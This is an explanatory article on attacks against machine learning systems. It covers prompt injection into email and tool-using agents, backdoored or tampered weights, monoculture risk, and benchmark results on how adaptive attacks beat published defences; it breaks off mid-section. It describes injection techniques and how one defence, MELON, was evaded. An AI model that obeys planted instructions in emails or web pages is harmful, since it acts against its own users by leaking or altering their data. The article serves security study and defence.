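# Cyberattacks on machine learning systems: remote manipulation, dependence on shared models, and compromised code and weights

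## The parts of a machine learning system and how attackers reach them

A machine learning system is software that gets most of its behaviour from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Attackers can break into it as they would any other software, with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. Because the system depends on data, they can also plant text that it later treats as an instruction, or change the numbers that shape its answers, without changing the program's code. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a common vocabulary for the field on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also warn that most defences are supported only by trial and error, and that today's widely used learning algorithms lack the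 kind of security proofs that underpin much of cryptography.

One example of a machine learning system is an insurance company's email assistant, which summarises each employee's inbox, drafts replies, looks things up in the company's files and sends messages on request. An outside developer made the model inside it, and thousands of other companies use the same model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a small number of general-purpose "foundation models" support a wide range of applications, and separate organisations often gather the data, train the model, host it and write the application around it.

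### From training data to tools

The assistant's model learns from training data, an enormous body of text that developers mostly collect from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion adjustable numbers would ideally be trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). No one can read that much text. Some public datasets are published as lists of web links, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what later downloaders receive. Planting examples in training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning.

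Training code turns the text into a model. It feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its predictions slightly better. The weights determine how the model responds, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model. Developers usually then train the model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning, and use human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

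The developer saves the weights in a file. Serving software loads that file into memory, accepts requests and returns answers. Some file formats can hold code as well as numbers. For example, pickle, a Python format long common for models, can run code when someone opens the file.

Each request then reaches the model as a single text that combines the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's message and the relevant emails. The assistant also has tools, which are functions such as "search the inbox" or "send a message". A system that uses tools in this way is called an agent, and it works in a loop. The surrounding program sends text to the model, the model outputs the name of a tool and the details needed to run it, and the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Once a tool has fetched a stranger's email, that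 email is therefore part of the input that determines the next tool call.

Together, the outside code, models, data and services from which the insurer assembles all this make up its supply chain.

### Three ways into the email assistant

The easiest attack is to send an email. An outsider could write a routine billing query and add a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to forward the finance department's messages to an outside address. When an employee asks for a morning summary, the assistant reads the email and forwards the messages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public hacking competition with a similar scenario, in which a fake marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the user saw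 a summary that looked normal. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI demonstration in which the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an old attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers fixed that by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model can't enforce such a separation, because it predicts each token from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never fix the weakness completely, and that they should judge the danger by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.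 OpenAI similarly says that an attacker needs both a source, meaning some way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that does harm in the wrong context. An attacker could do much less with an assistant that could read strangers' emails but couldn't send, delete or look up anything, though the assistant could still produce a false summary.

An attacker can exploit a flaw in the shared model without any interest in the insurer. The attacker opens an account with the same model, experiments until some wording reliably makes it treat email text as a command, and sends that wording to staff at every company that might use the model. This situation, in which many organisations depend on the same model or component, is called monoculture. The wording may even work on other developers' models. Researchers call it transfer when an attack developed against one model works against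 another.

Suppose instead that the insurer runs the model on its own computers. Someone on its staff downloads the weights from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets, but the attacker has arranged for the download to be a bad copy. *Model Manipulation*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, lists several ways to do this, including a compromised supplier, an insider, stolen credentials and tampering while someone packages the file. The bad copy might run the attacker's code when someone opens it. Or it might contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase in an email. Reviewers can read source code for signs of sabotage, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that there may be no comparable way to audit weights.

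These routes can combine. An attacker who tampers with a model before its release also creates a flaw that every user shares.

### What each part has to lose

Security engineers usually sort harm by three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity that only authorised people can change it, and availability that it works when people need it. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, applies them to machine learning and points out that attackers can often get around a permission without breaking it. Users who report harmless pictures as violent, for example, may shift a content-moderation model that they have no right to edit. For the email assistant, breaches could look like this:

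| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Repeated questions draw private training text out of the model | Poisoned examples teach it a false or harmful response | Masses of bad examples make it too inaccurate to use |
| Training code | A rival copies the developer's methods | An altered library inserts a backdoor | Sabotaged code halts training |
| Weights and their file | An intruder copies them | An intruder swaps in a doctored version | An intruder deletes or corrupts the file |
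| Loading and serving software | A bug shows one customer's requests to another | An intruder rewrites answers on their way out | A flood of costly requests ties up the machines |
| Inputs | An outsider obtains the system prompt | An email carries hidden instructions | An email sets the model a long, pointless task |
| Tools | The assistant forwards private mail | The assistant changes or deletes records | Hidden text tells the model it may not use search |

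### Describing and measuring an attack

How seriously the insurer should take any cell of that table depends on who is attacking. A threat model is a description of what the attacker sees, controls and wants. The sender of the hostile email controls one message, can't see the inbox and wants the finance department's mail. An insider at the model's developer might see the training code and control the weights. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, and grey-box if it falls between the two.

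In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, file or web page. They could also read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they were trying to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. They did not study attacks that build up over several exchanges.

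The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack achieves its goal. The two rates can differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model from Anthropic, was the most resistant of the 13 in the competition. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it succeeded, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Repeated attempts account for much of the gap. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which passes one half at 139 attempts. If the 12,000 attempts were also spread evenly, each scenario would receive about 324, and the formula would predict at least one success in about 80% of scenarios. The actual share was less than half that, which suggests that successes were concentrated in scenarios where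 the model was weak or where participants focused their effort.

Test results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. Many tests replay a fixed list of known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and changes the attack. Participants did this in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge to slip instructions past an email assistant's defences and trigger tool calls that its user had not authorised. Fixed lists are easy to run and repeat, but a defence can do well on one simply because its designers had already seen the attacks in the list. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very strong but soon fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen.

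### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The hostile email is an example of prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for that party and against its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also describes the attacker as someone other than the user or the AI. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its own rules. For example, an employee jailbreaks the assistant by coaxing it into writing a phishing email that it would normally refuse to write.

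Sources define prompt injection differently, which makes some published figures hard to compare. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term, defines it by the combination of a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted input, so a user who types hostile text into someone else's application also counts. Vassilev and colleagues call that case direct prompt injection, and call it indirect when the hostile text comes from a third party. The vendor Pillar Security notes that the security catalogues OWASP and MITRE ATLAS class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

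Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in technique, since an attacker can put a jailbreak inside an email, but their remedies overlap less. A provider can ban a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its model. After a prompt injection, the account in the logs belongs to the victim, so banning it would not stop the attacker.

### Open weights and provider interfaces

An open-weight model is one whose weights its developer has published for anyone to download. Other models stay on a provider's computers, and customers can only send requests and receive answers through an interface. This difference affects how an attacker searches for weaknesses. *Security and Privacy* describes the search as finding, for an ordinary input *x*, a small change *δ* that makes the model *f* produce the attacker's chosen output *o*, so that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *o*. An attacker who has the weights can calculate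 which changes push the output towards *o*. An attacker who has only the interface must try changes and observe the results, which takes longer, particularly if the provider limits the number of requests and withholds the model's confidence scores.

Someone who holds the weights can also test attacks in private, without a provider logging them, and can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the copies. A provider that keeps its weights private can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and correct the model for all its customers at once, but attacks developed on open-weight models sometimes work on closed ones too. Closed weights are also worth stealing. Copying them out of the network that holds them is called exfiltration. RAND defines five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, according to how capable an attacker a developer's protection should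 stop.

If the insurer downloads an open-weight model, it can keep its mail on its own machines, but it has to check the file and install any corrected version itself. If it uses a provider's interface instead, it has to trust the provider with its mail. Confidential computing, which runs a program in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read, is meant to reduce the need for that trust.

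### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use theory to work out what follows from stated assumptions, such as how losses grow when many companies share one flaw, or whether any inspection could find a well-made backdoor. Controlled experiments measure how often an attack succeeds under a known threat model, but not how often criminals attempt it. Researchers can survey public model hubs to count the files that could run code on a user's machine. Incident reports establish that attacks have happened outside the laboratory, but they are a poor basis for estimating frequency because some victims never notice an attack and others don't disclose it. Expert assessments address questions that outsiders can hardly test, such as whether a developer could keep a determined government from stealing its weights.

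## Theory: how a shared model multiplies losses

Serious debate about monoculture in computing began with operating systems. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the US in 2002, so most computers had the same flaws. The Nimda and Slammer worms had already spread through Windows machines, with each infected computer attacking others. Geer and colleagues called this cascade failure, and thought the worms spread so quickly because nearly all their targets were alike.

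A spare server helps when the main one breaks down at random, because the two will rarely break down together, but to guard against an attack that works on both, a company needs a different kind of server. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. Under that rule, one attack could still reach half the machines. Bradner (2004) estimated that an organisation using ten unrelated systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk, but doubted that anyone could find more than three such systems.

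In 2007, when the US Air Force was planning to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop machines, a group of experts met to consider the danger. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reported their view that the danger depends on how the attacker gets in. A monoculture helps against attacks that exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up, because experts can work out one safe set-up and copy it everywhere. It makes things worse when attacks exploit an error in the software itself, because every copy contains the error. Diversity makes it easier for attackers to break into one machine and use it to reach others that trust it, because they need only one way in and can choose among the flaws of many different systems.

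The experts believed that set-up mistakes were the most common weakness, though they had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to go ahead and to add artificial diversity, in which a tool randomly rearranges each copy of a program without changing what it does. An attack that relies on finding something at a particular place in memory will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. Microsoft had already announced a version of this for Windows Vista. Geer, who had lost his job at a consulting company after the 2003 report, called Microsoft's change of direction "total vindication" (CIO Insight, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that the usual warning about monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible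 defence.

That remedy doesn't carry over well to language models. Schneider noted that artificial diversity can't stop attacks that exploit the meaning of an interface rather than how a program implements it. Prompt injection works through the meaning of text, and rearranging the memory of the program that runs the model wouldn't change that meaning.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) applied the monoculture argument to AI. One of its examples was a slightly altered stop sign that people would still recognise but a self-driving car might not. If many robots depend on one AI system on a central server, or if they run identical systems and meet the same stimuli, a single attack could make them all fail together "on an otherwise implausible scale". The worst case it described was an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons. An attacker only has to break into the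 server or put the same input in front of many copies, whereas a Windows worm had to spread from machine to machine.

### Heartbleed

Companies may depend on the same component without knowing it. OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts internet connections. In 2014 Apache and Nginx, two competing web servers, both relied on it, as did many mail servers, databases and private-network products. A website owner who chose Nginx over Apache for diversity would still have run the same encryption code.

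That code contained a mistake, later named Heartbleed. Two connected computers can check that the connection is still working by exchanging a "heartbeat", in which one sends a short piece of data, states its length, and gets the same data back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. Anyone who overstated it got back their own data plus up to about 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory from the other computer, which could include passwords and the secret keys that protect the site's traffic.

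The Heartbleed bug had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years when the project disclosed it on April 7, 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that it initially affected 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular, and at least 44 of the top 100. In network traffic recorded at four sites, they found no sign of attacks before the disclosure. Attempts to exploit the bug began less than a day later and eventually came from almost 700 sources.

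The repair was a simple check on the length, and one release made it available to everyone. All but five of the top 100 sites had installed it within 24 hours. Smaller sites were slower, and almost two months later 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Patching also could not secure keys that attackers might already have copied. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their security certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old secret key, which made the replacement useless.

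In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) took Heartbleed as a warning for machine learning, where developers routinely build on shared libraries, datasets and trained models. TensorFlow, one such library, had about 4 million downloads a month from a single site in early 2021. A flaw in such a library would closely resemble Heartbleed, and the maintainers could fix it in much the same way. But prompt injection may have no fix equivalent to Heartbleed's length check, so customers could remain partly exposed even after installing an update.

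### Correlated failures

Suppose *N* companies use an AI assistant, and each has probability *p* of being successfully attacked in a given year. The expected number of breaches is *Np*, whether or not the companies share a model. Sharing a model changes how widely the number varies around that average.

Count each company as 1 if it suffers a breach and 0 if it doesn't. The variance for one company is *p*(1 − *p*). If any two companies have correlation *r*, their covariance is *rp*(1 − *p*), and there are *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of companies. Adding the variances and covariances gives the variance of the total:

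*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The standard deviation is the square root of this. With 1,000 companies and a 1% risk for each, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Expected breaches | Standard deviation | Number of independent companies that would spread the risk equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1 |

At *r* = 1, there is a 99% chance that no company is breached and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of spreading risk over many companies, and adding more companies hardly helps. With 100,000 companies, the standard deviation would be about 3% of the expected number of breaches if the companies were independent, but still more than three times the expected number at *r* = 0.1.

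The correlation *r* doesn't determine the worst case, however. Suppose there is a 9% chance each year that someone exploits a shared flaw and breaches about 109 of the 1,000 companies, and there are no other breaches. That gives an average of 10 breaches a year and a correlation of 0.1. The average and correlation are the same if nine years in ten bring around ten unrelated breaches, nearly all the other years bring none, and about one year in a thousand brings all 1,000 at once. An insurer would want to know which situation it faced, but couldn't tell from *r* alone.

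Sharing a model makes losses more erratic, but it makes them larger on average only if harm grows faster than the number of breaches. It probably does, because when 1,000 breaches happen at once, every victim needs the same few specialists in the same week, and customers can't easily move to a competitor that is still working. If harm grew with the square of the number of breaches, for example, average harm would be ten times as high at *r* = 0.1 as at *r* = 0, and 91 times as high at *r* = 1.

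Real correlations between users of the same software are well below 1. Schneier (2010), in *Software Monoculture*, pointed out that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Machines with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. Schneier had co-written the 2003 report, but by 2010 he thought it had treated computers too much like genetically identical potatoes. Companies that share an AI model also give it different instructions, tools and permissions, so an email that hijacks one assistant may have no effect on another.

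The formula also treats *p* as fixed. In practice, sharing a model could raise *p*, because attackers prefer popular targets, or lower it, because the vendor of a popular product can afford better protection.

### What an attacker earns

Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, argued that common products suffer more attacks because they are more attractive targets and because an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it reaches are vulnerable. How much an AI model attracts attackers depends largely on how many victims they can reach with the same attack.

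Suppose an attacker spends $100,000 developing a way to hijack a particular model. The method works in 10% of the deployments where the attacker tries it, and each success yields $500. If 10,000 companies use the model, the attacker succeeds against 1,000 of them and takes $500,000, a profit of $400,000. If the same companies were divided equally among ten models, an attack on one model would reach 1,000 companies, succeed against 100 and take $50,000, half of what it cost. Attacking all ten would cost $1 million and bring in only $500,000.

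This protection disappears if the attack transfers. Let *t* be the attack's success rate on the other nine models as a fraction of its success rate on the original. The attacker's takings are then $50,000 × (1 + 9*t*), which covers the cost once *t* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. Since the attack succeeds 10% of the time on the model it targets, it needs a success rate of only about 1.1% on the others.

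Adding still more models raises the threshold, but never above 20%. With very many models, nearly all the takings come from transfer and approach $500,000 × *t*, so if *t* is above 20%, the attack pays however many models share the market. Experiments are needed to measure how much attacks transfer between real models.

The result also depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If each attack cost $40,000 instead of $100,000, each of the ten models would be worth attacking separately, and an attacker who did so would make $100,000 in all. Diversity deters attackers in this example only because developing an attack costs more than the attacker can take from one model's users.

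O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used similar reasoning to ask when criminals would start attacking Apple's Macs. O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software stopped 80% of attacks on other computers and that Mac users had none. MacSurfer gives the equation as (1 − 0.8)*fv* = (1 − *f*)*v*, where *f* is the market share of the other computers, *v* is the value of each victim, and the two targets are equally attractive when the sides are equal. Macs therefore become worth attacking when they reach about one sixth of the market, or one eleventh if antivirus software stops 90% of attacks. By this logic, a company that picks an unusual AI model for safety may lose the benefit as popular models become harder to attack, even if its own model gains no users.

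Companies choosing a model have little reason to consider how their choice affects other users' risk. In the example, an attack breaks even at 2,000 users, so the next customer makes the model worth attacking and exposes the 2,000 companies already using it. Freedom to Tinker described this as an externality, a cost that a buyer imposes on others without paying for it. The blog predicted that popular products would be adopted too widely, because the people affected have no practical way to pay newcomers to stay away.

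### Worse decisions without an attacker

Individually sensible choices can also make a group worse off without an attack. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either human, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

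The firm that hires first should want the most accurate ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the second has to take the algorithm's second choice, and any error that pushed a good candidate down the list affects it too. Its own evaluator would give a less accurate but independent opinion of the remaining candidates.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can leave both firms worse off if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Then, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if both used human evaluators.

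To see why, suppose two firms use the same algorithm, and it is just accurate enough that either firm would do equally well by switching to a human while its rival kept the algorithm. If one firm switches, it loses nothing. If its rival then switches too, the first firm gains because it now faces a weaker competitor. By symmetry, both firms are better off when both use humans. If the algorithm were very slightly more accurate, neither firm would give it up alone, but both would still gain by giving it up together. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower.

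The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. The effect depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and firms should use the most accurate ranking available. A sufficiently accurate algorithm beats separate human evaluators even when every firm uses it.

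Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved a limit on the damage. (This Kleinberg is Robert; Raghavan's co-author is Jon.) With any number of firms and sources of advice, if no firm can gain by changing its own source, the firms together still get at least half of the best achievable total. The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible arrangement. If at least half the value in the best arrangement comes from candidates whom other firms have already hired by the time a given firm's turn comes, that value counts towards the actual outcome too, because those candidates have jobs in it. Otherwise, more than half the value comes from candidates who are still available, and firms could expect to get at least that much by switching, one at a time, to the advice they use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching,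 they must already be getting at least that much.

The guarantee requires that no candidate has negative value and that each source is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. The losses are unbounded if sources can violate the ordering condition by any amount. Neither paper includes an attacker, so the factor of two is not an upper limit on the harm from a cyberattack. The lesson for AI is that companies can each pick the best model available and still have too little variety as a group.

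### The case for sharing

The same calculation applies to defenders. Suppose that finding and fixing the flaw in the earlier example costs $100,000, and that victims lose exactly what the attacker takes. If all 10,000 companies use one model, its developer can spend $100,000 to prevent $500,000 of losses. With ten models, each developer would have to spend $100,000 to prevent $50,000 of losses, so some might reasonably decide not to fix the flaw. Protecting all the companies would cost $1 million.

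*AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) reports that an AI system from the security company AISLE found all twelve of the new flaws that OpenSSL announced on January 27, 2026. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* (2026) lists fixes for one of them in three version lines. Everyone who uses the library can benefit from that search, including organisations that could not have paid for it. But attackers can also use AI to look for flaws, and anything that makes attacks cheaper weakens the deterrent effect of having many models.

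Variety also has running costs. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange about the Microsoft report, Aucsmith observed that airlines standardise their aircraft, even though a design fault could ground a whole type, because it makes purchasing, operation and maintenance cheaper. Schneier argued that one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two run by less expert staff. He also thought that "two is little better than one", since traditional potato farming in South America got its resilience from hundreds of varieties.

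Identical systems can even help protect each other. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of the same program share the work of watching for flaws and attacks, and alert each other when they detect one. An AI provider could similarly use an attack on one customer to protect the others.

Whether a second model makes a company safer depends on whether an attacker has to defeat both models or just one. Suppose the insurer gives two assistants, built on different models, access to the same finance mail. An attacker who hijacks either one can steal the mail. If each has an independent 1% chance of being hijacked, the chance that at least one is hijacked is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, compared with 1% for a single assistant. With ten assistants it would be 9.6%. *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (Geer, 2005) used the same formula for a company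 in which one infected computer can infect all the rest. With 5,000 computers, the company has an even chance of disaster when each computer's risk is about 1 in 7,200.

The insurer could instead use the second model as a check and send a message only if both models approve it. An attacker would then have to fool both. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, if the models fail independently. It rises to about 0.11% if their failures have a correlation of 0.1, and to 1% if the same text always fools both, in which case the check adds no protection. Buying from two developers doesn't guarantee independence. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

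## Experiments on hijacking AI agents through the content they read

The calculations so far assumed that an attack on an AI model works 1% or 10% of the time. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure the actual success rate of prompt injection. It varies widely between models and depends on how many tries the attacker gets and how much the attacker can learn from each failure.

### Why prompt injection works

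The program that calls the email assistant's model keeps the system prompt, the employee's request and any fetched emails as a list of messages, each labelled by source. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the program joins this list into a single string before each call to the model. The labels remain only as short markers inside that string.

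The model reads the string as one sequence of tokens, and any token can affect what it predicts next, regardless of who wrote it. If an email contains an instruction to forward the finance department's messages, that instruction can raise the probability of a "send message" tool call, much as it would if the employee had typed it. The surrounding program receives a correctly formed tool call and runs it.

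Developers try to counter this by training the model on many examples in which a tool's result contains a command and the correct response ignores it. The model learns to give such commands less weight, which makes hijacking less likely, but an attacker can search for text that the examples didn't cover. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that current models do not perfectly distinguish instructions from data. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

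Some successful injections imitate a trusted source, such as a system message. Others present the attacker's command as a routine part of the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note claiming that company policy requires staff to delete a certain tracking file whenever they reschedule a meeting. Someone reading only the note would have little reason to suspect an attack.

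A model can't ignore every instruction it reads, because users often want it to act on what it finds. In one standard test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The agent has to take the amount and account number from the file but ignore an instruction in the same file to send money somewhere else.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could plant text where a model would later retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection. Early research on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They found that when Microsoft's Bing Chat read a web page for a user, it would follow instructions on the page that the user couldn't see. They also described short injections with instructions to fetch longer ones, and emails that could make an assistant send the same injection to other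 people. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. Their evidence consisted of demonstrations, so it didn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

### Tests with fixed attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became the most popular test of these attacks. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. For example, a user might ask how many appointments there are today, while planted text tells the agent to email a security code to a stranger. Ordinary code then checks the simulated inbox or bank account to see whether the attack worked. The designers didn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

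In 2024, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks against the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the content. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models released around mid-2025. Debenedetti and colleagues had expected something like this. They made AgentDojo easy to extend with new attacks and warned that a defence against any single attack is very easy to build.

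Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested it only with a fixed set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. Of 1,799 prompts containing those injections, 92% worked on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% worked on Gemini 2.5, which the company had trained to resist prompt injection. The team then reran its attack-finding programs against Gemini 2.5. In a calendar scenario, the best resulting injection extracted the user's passport number in 94.6% of test conversations.

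### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did the same to 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly generated injections, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next batch. In the version they used most on agents, a language model rewrote the most promising injections, and the program kept the best from each round.

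Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The adaptive attack succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The table gives the results for the main defences that they tested on agents:

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
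| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

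MELON relies on the idea that if an agent makes a tool call without a relevant request from the user, the call must come from the planted text. It therefore runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise what its tools returned. Given this information, the attacking program found injections that told any system doing a summary to ignore them. The harmful tool call then appeared only in the first run, so MELON had no matching call in the second run to compare it with.

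Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of scenarios where they could compare these attackers with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results show that the defences can fail, but not what resources an attacker would need to defeat them. The researchers deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and for each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them.

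### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, tested models rather than add-on defences. It ran for three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. The website gave each model a random name so that participants couldn't target a particular company.

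In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it triggered the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. By this standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks worked more often on tool-calling agents (4.8%) than on agents operating a computer (3.1%) or writing code (2.5%).

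Because of the concealment rule, these figures understate how often the agents did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate, but left a clue visible to the user in nearly half of those cases. Such a clue might help the user undo the damage, but it can't stop an email the agent has already sent.

The most successful strategy, planting text that looked like the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models, so this figure may not apply to models that reason at length before they answer. General ability was only weakly related to resistance to attack, and Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more.

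Participants kept finding new attacks, and for every model the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Some also worked on models other than the one they were written for. But a saved collection of attacks quickly becomes outdated, even when people wrote them. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, less than 1% of the attacks collected in the Arena worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

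### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether such low figures meant the problem was nearly solved. In November 2026 they published a test in which AI agents carried out the attacks. The researchers made 100 scenarios with tools from 53 subject areas. In each one, the user's task and the attacker's goal came from unrelated areas. For example, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record a particular blood pressure reading in a health app.

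The researchers chose mostly harmless goals for the attacker because they wanted to measure only whether the model followed instructions from the wrong source. A model might refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises the danger, even though it would have followed a less alarming instruction from the same stranger. The researchers also point out that an attacker might build a harmful result out of harmless-looking steps.

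Sixteen agents worked on each scenario, in eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 injections, for a total of 320 per scenario. After each test, the agent saw the target's response and received a score. An injection earned partial credit if the target called the right tool with the wrong details, so the agents could tell when they were getting closer. They could also post notes for their teammates, read summaries of other teams' notes and look up the best injections from any team.

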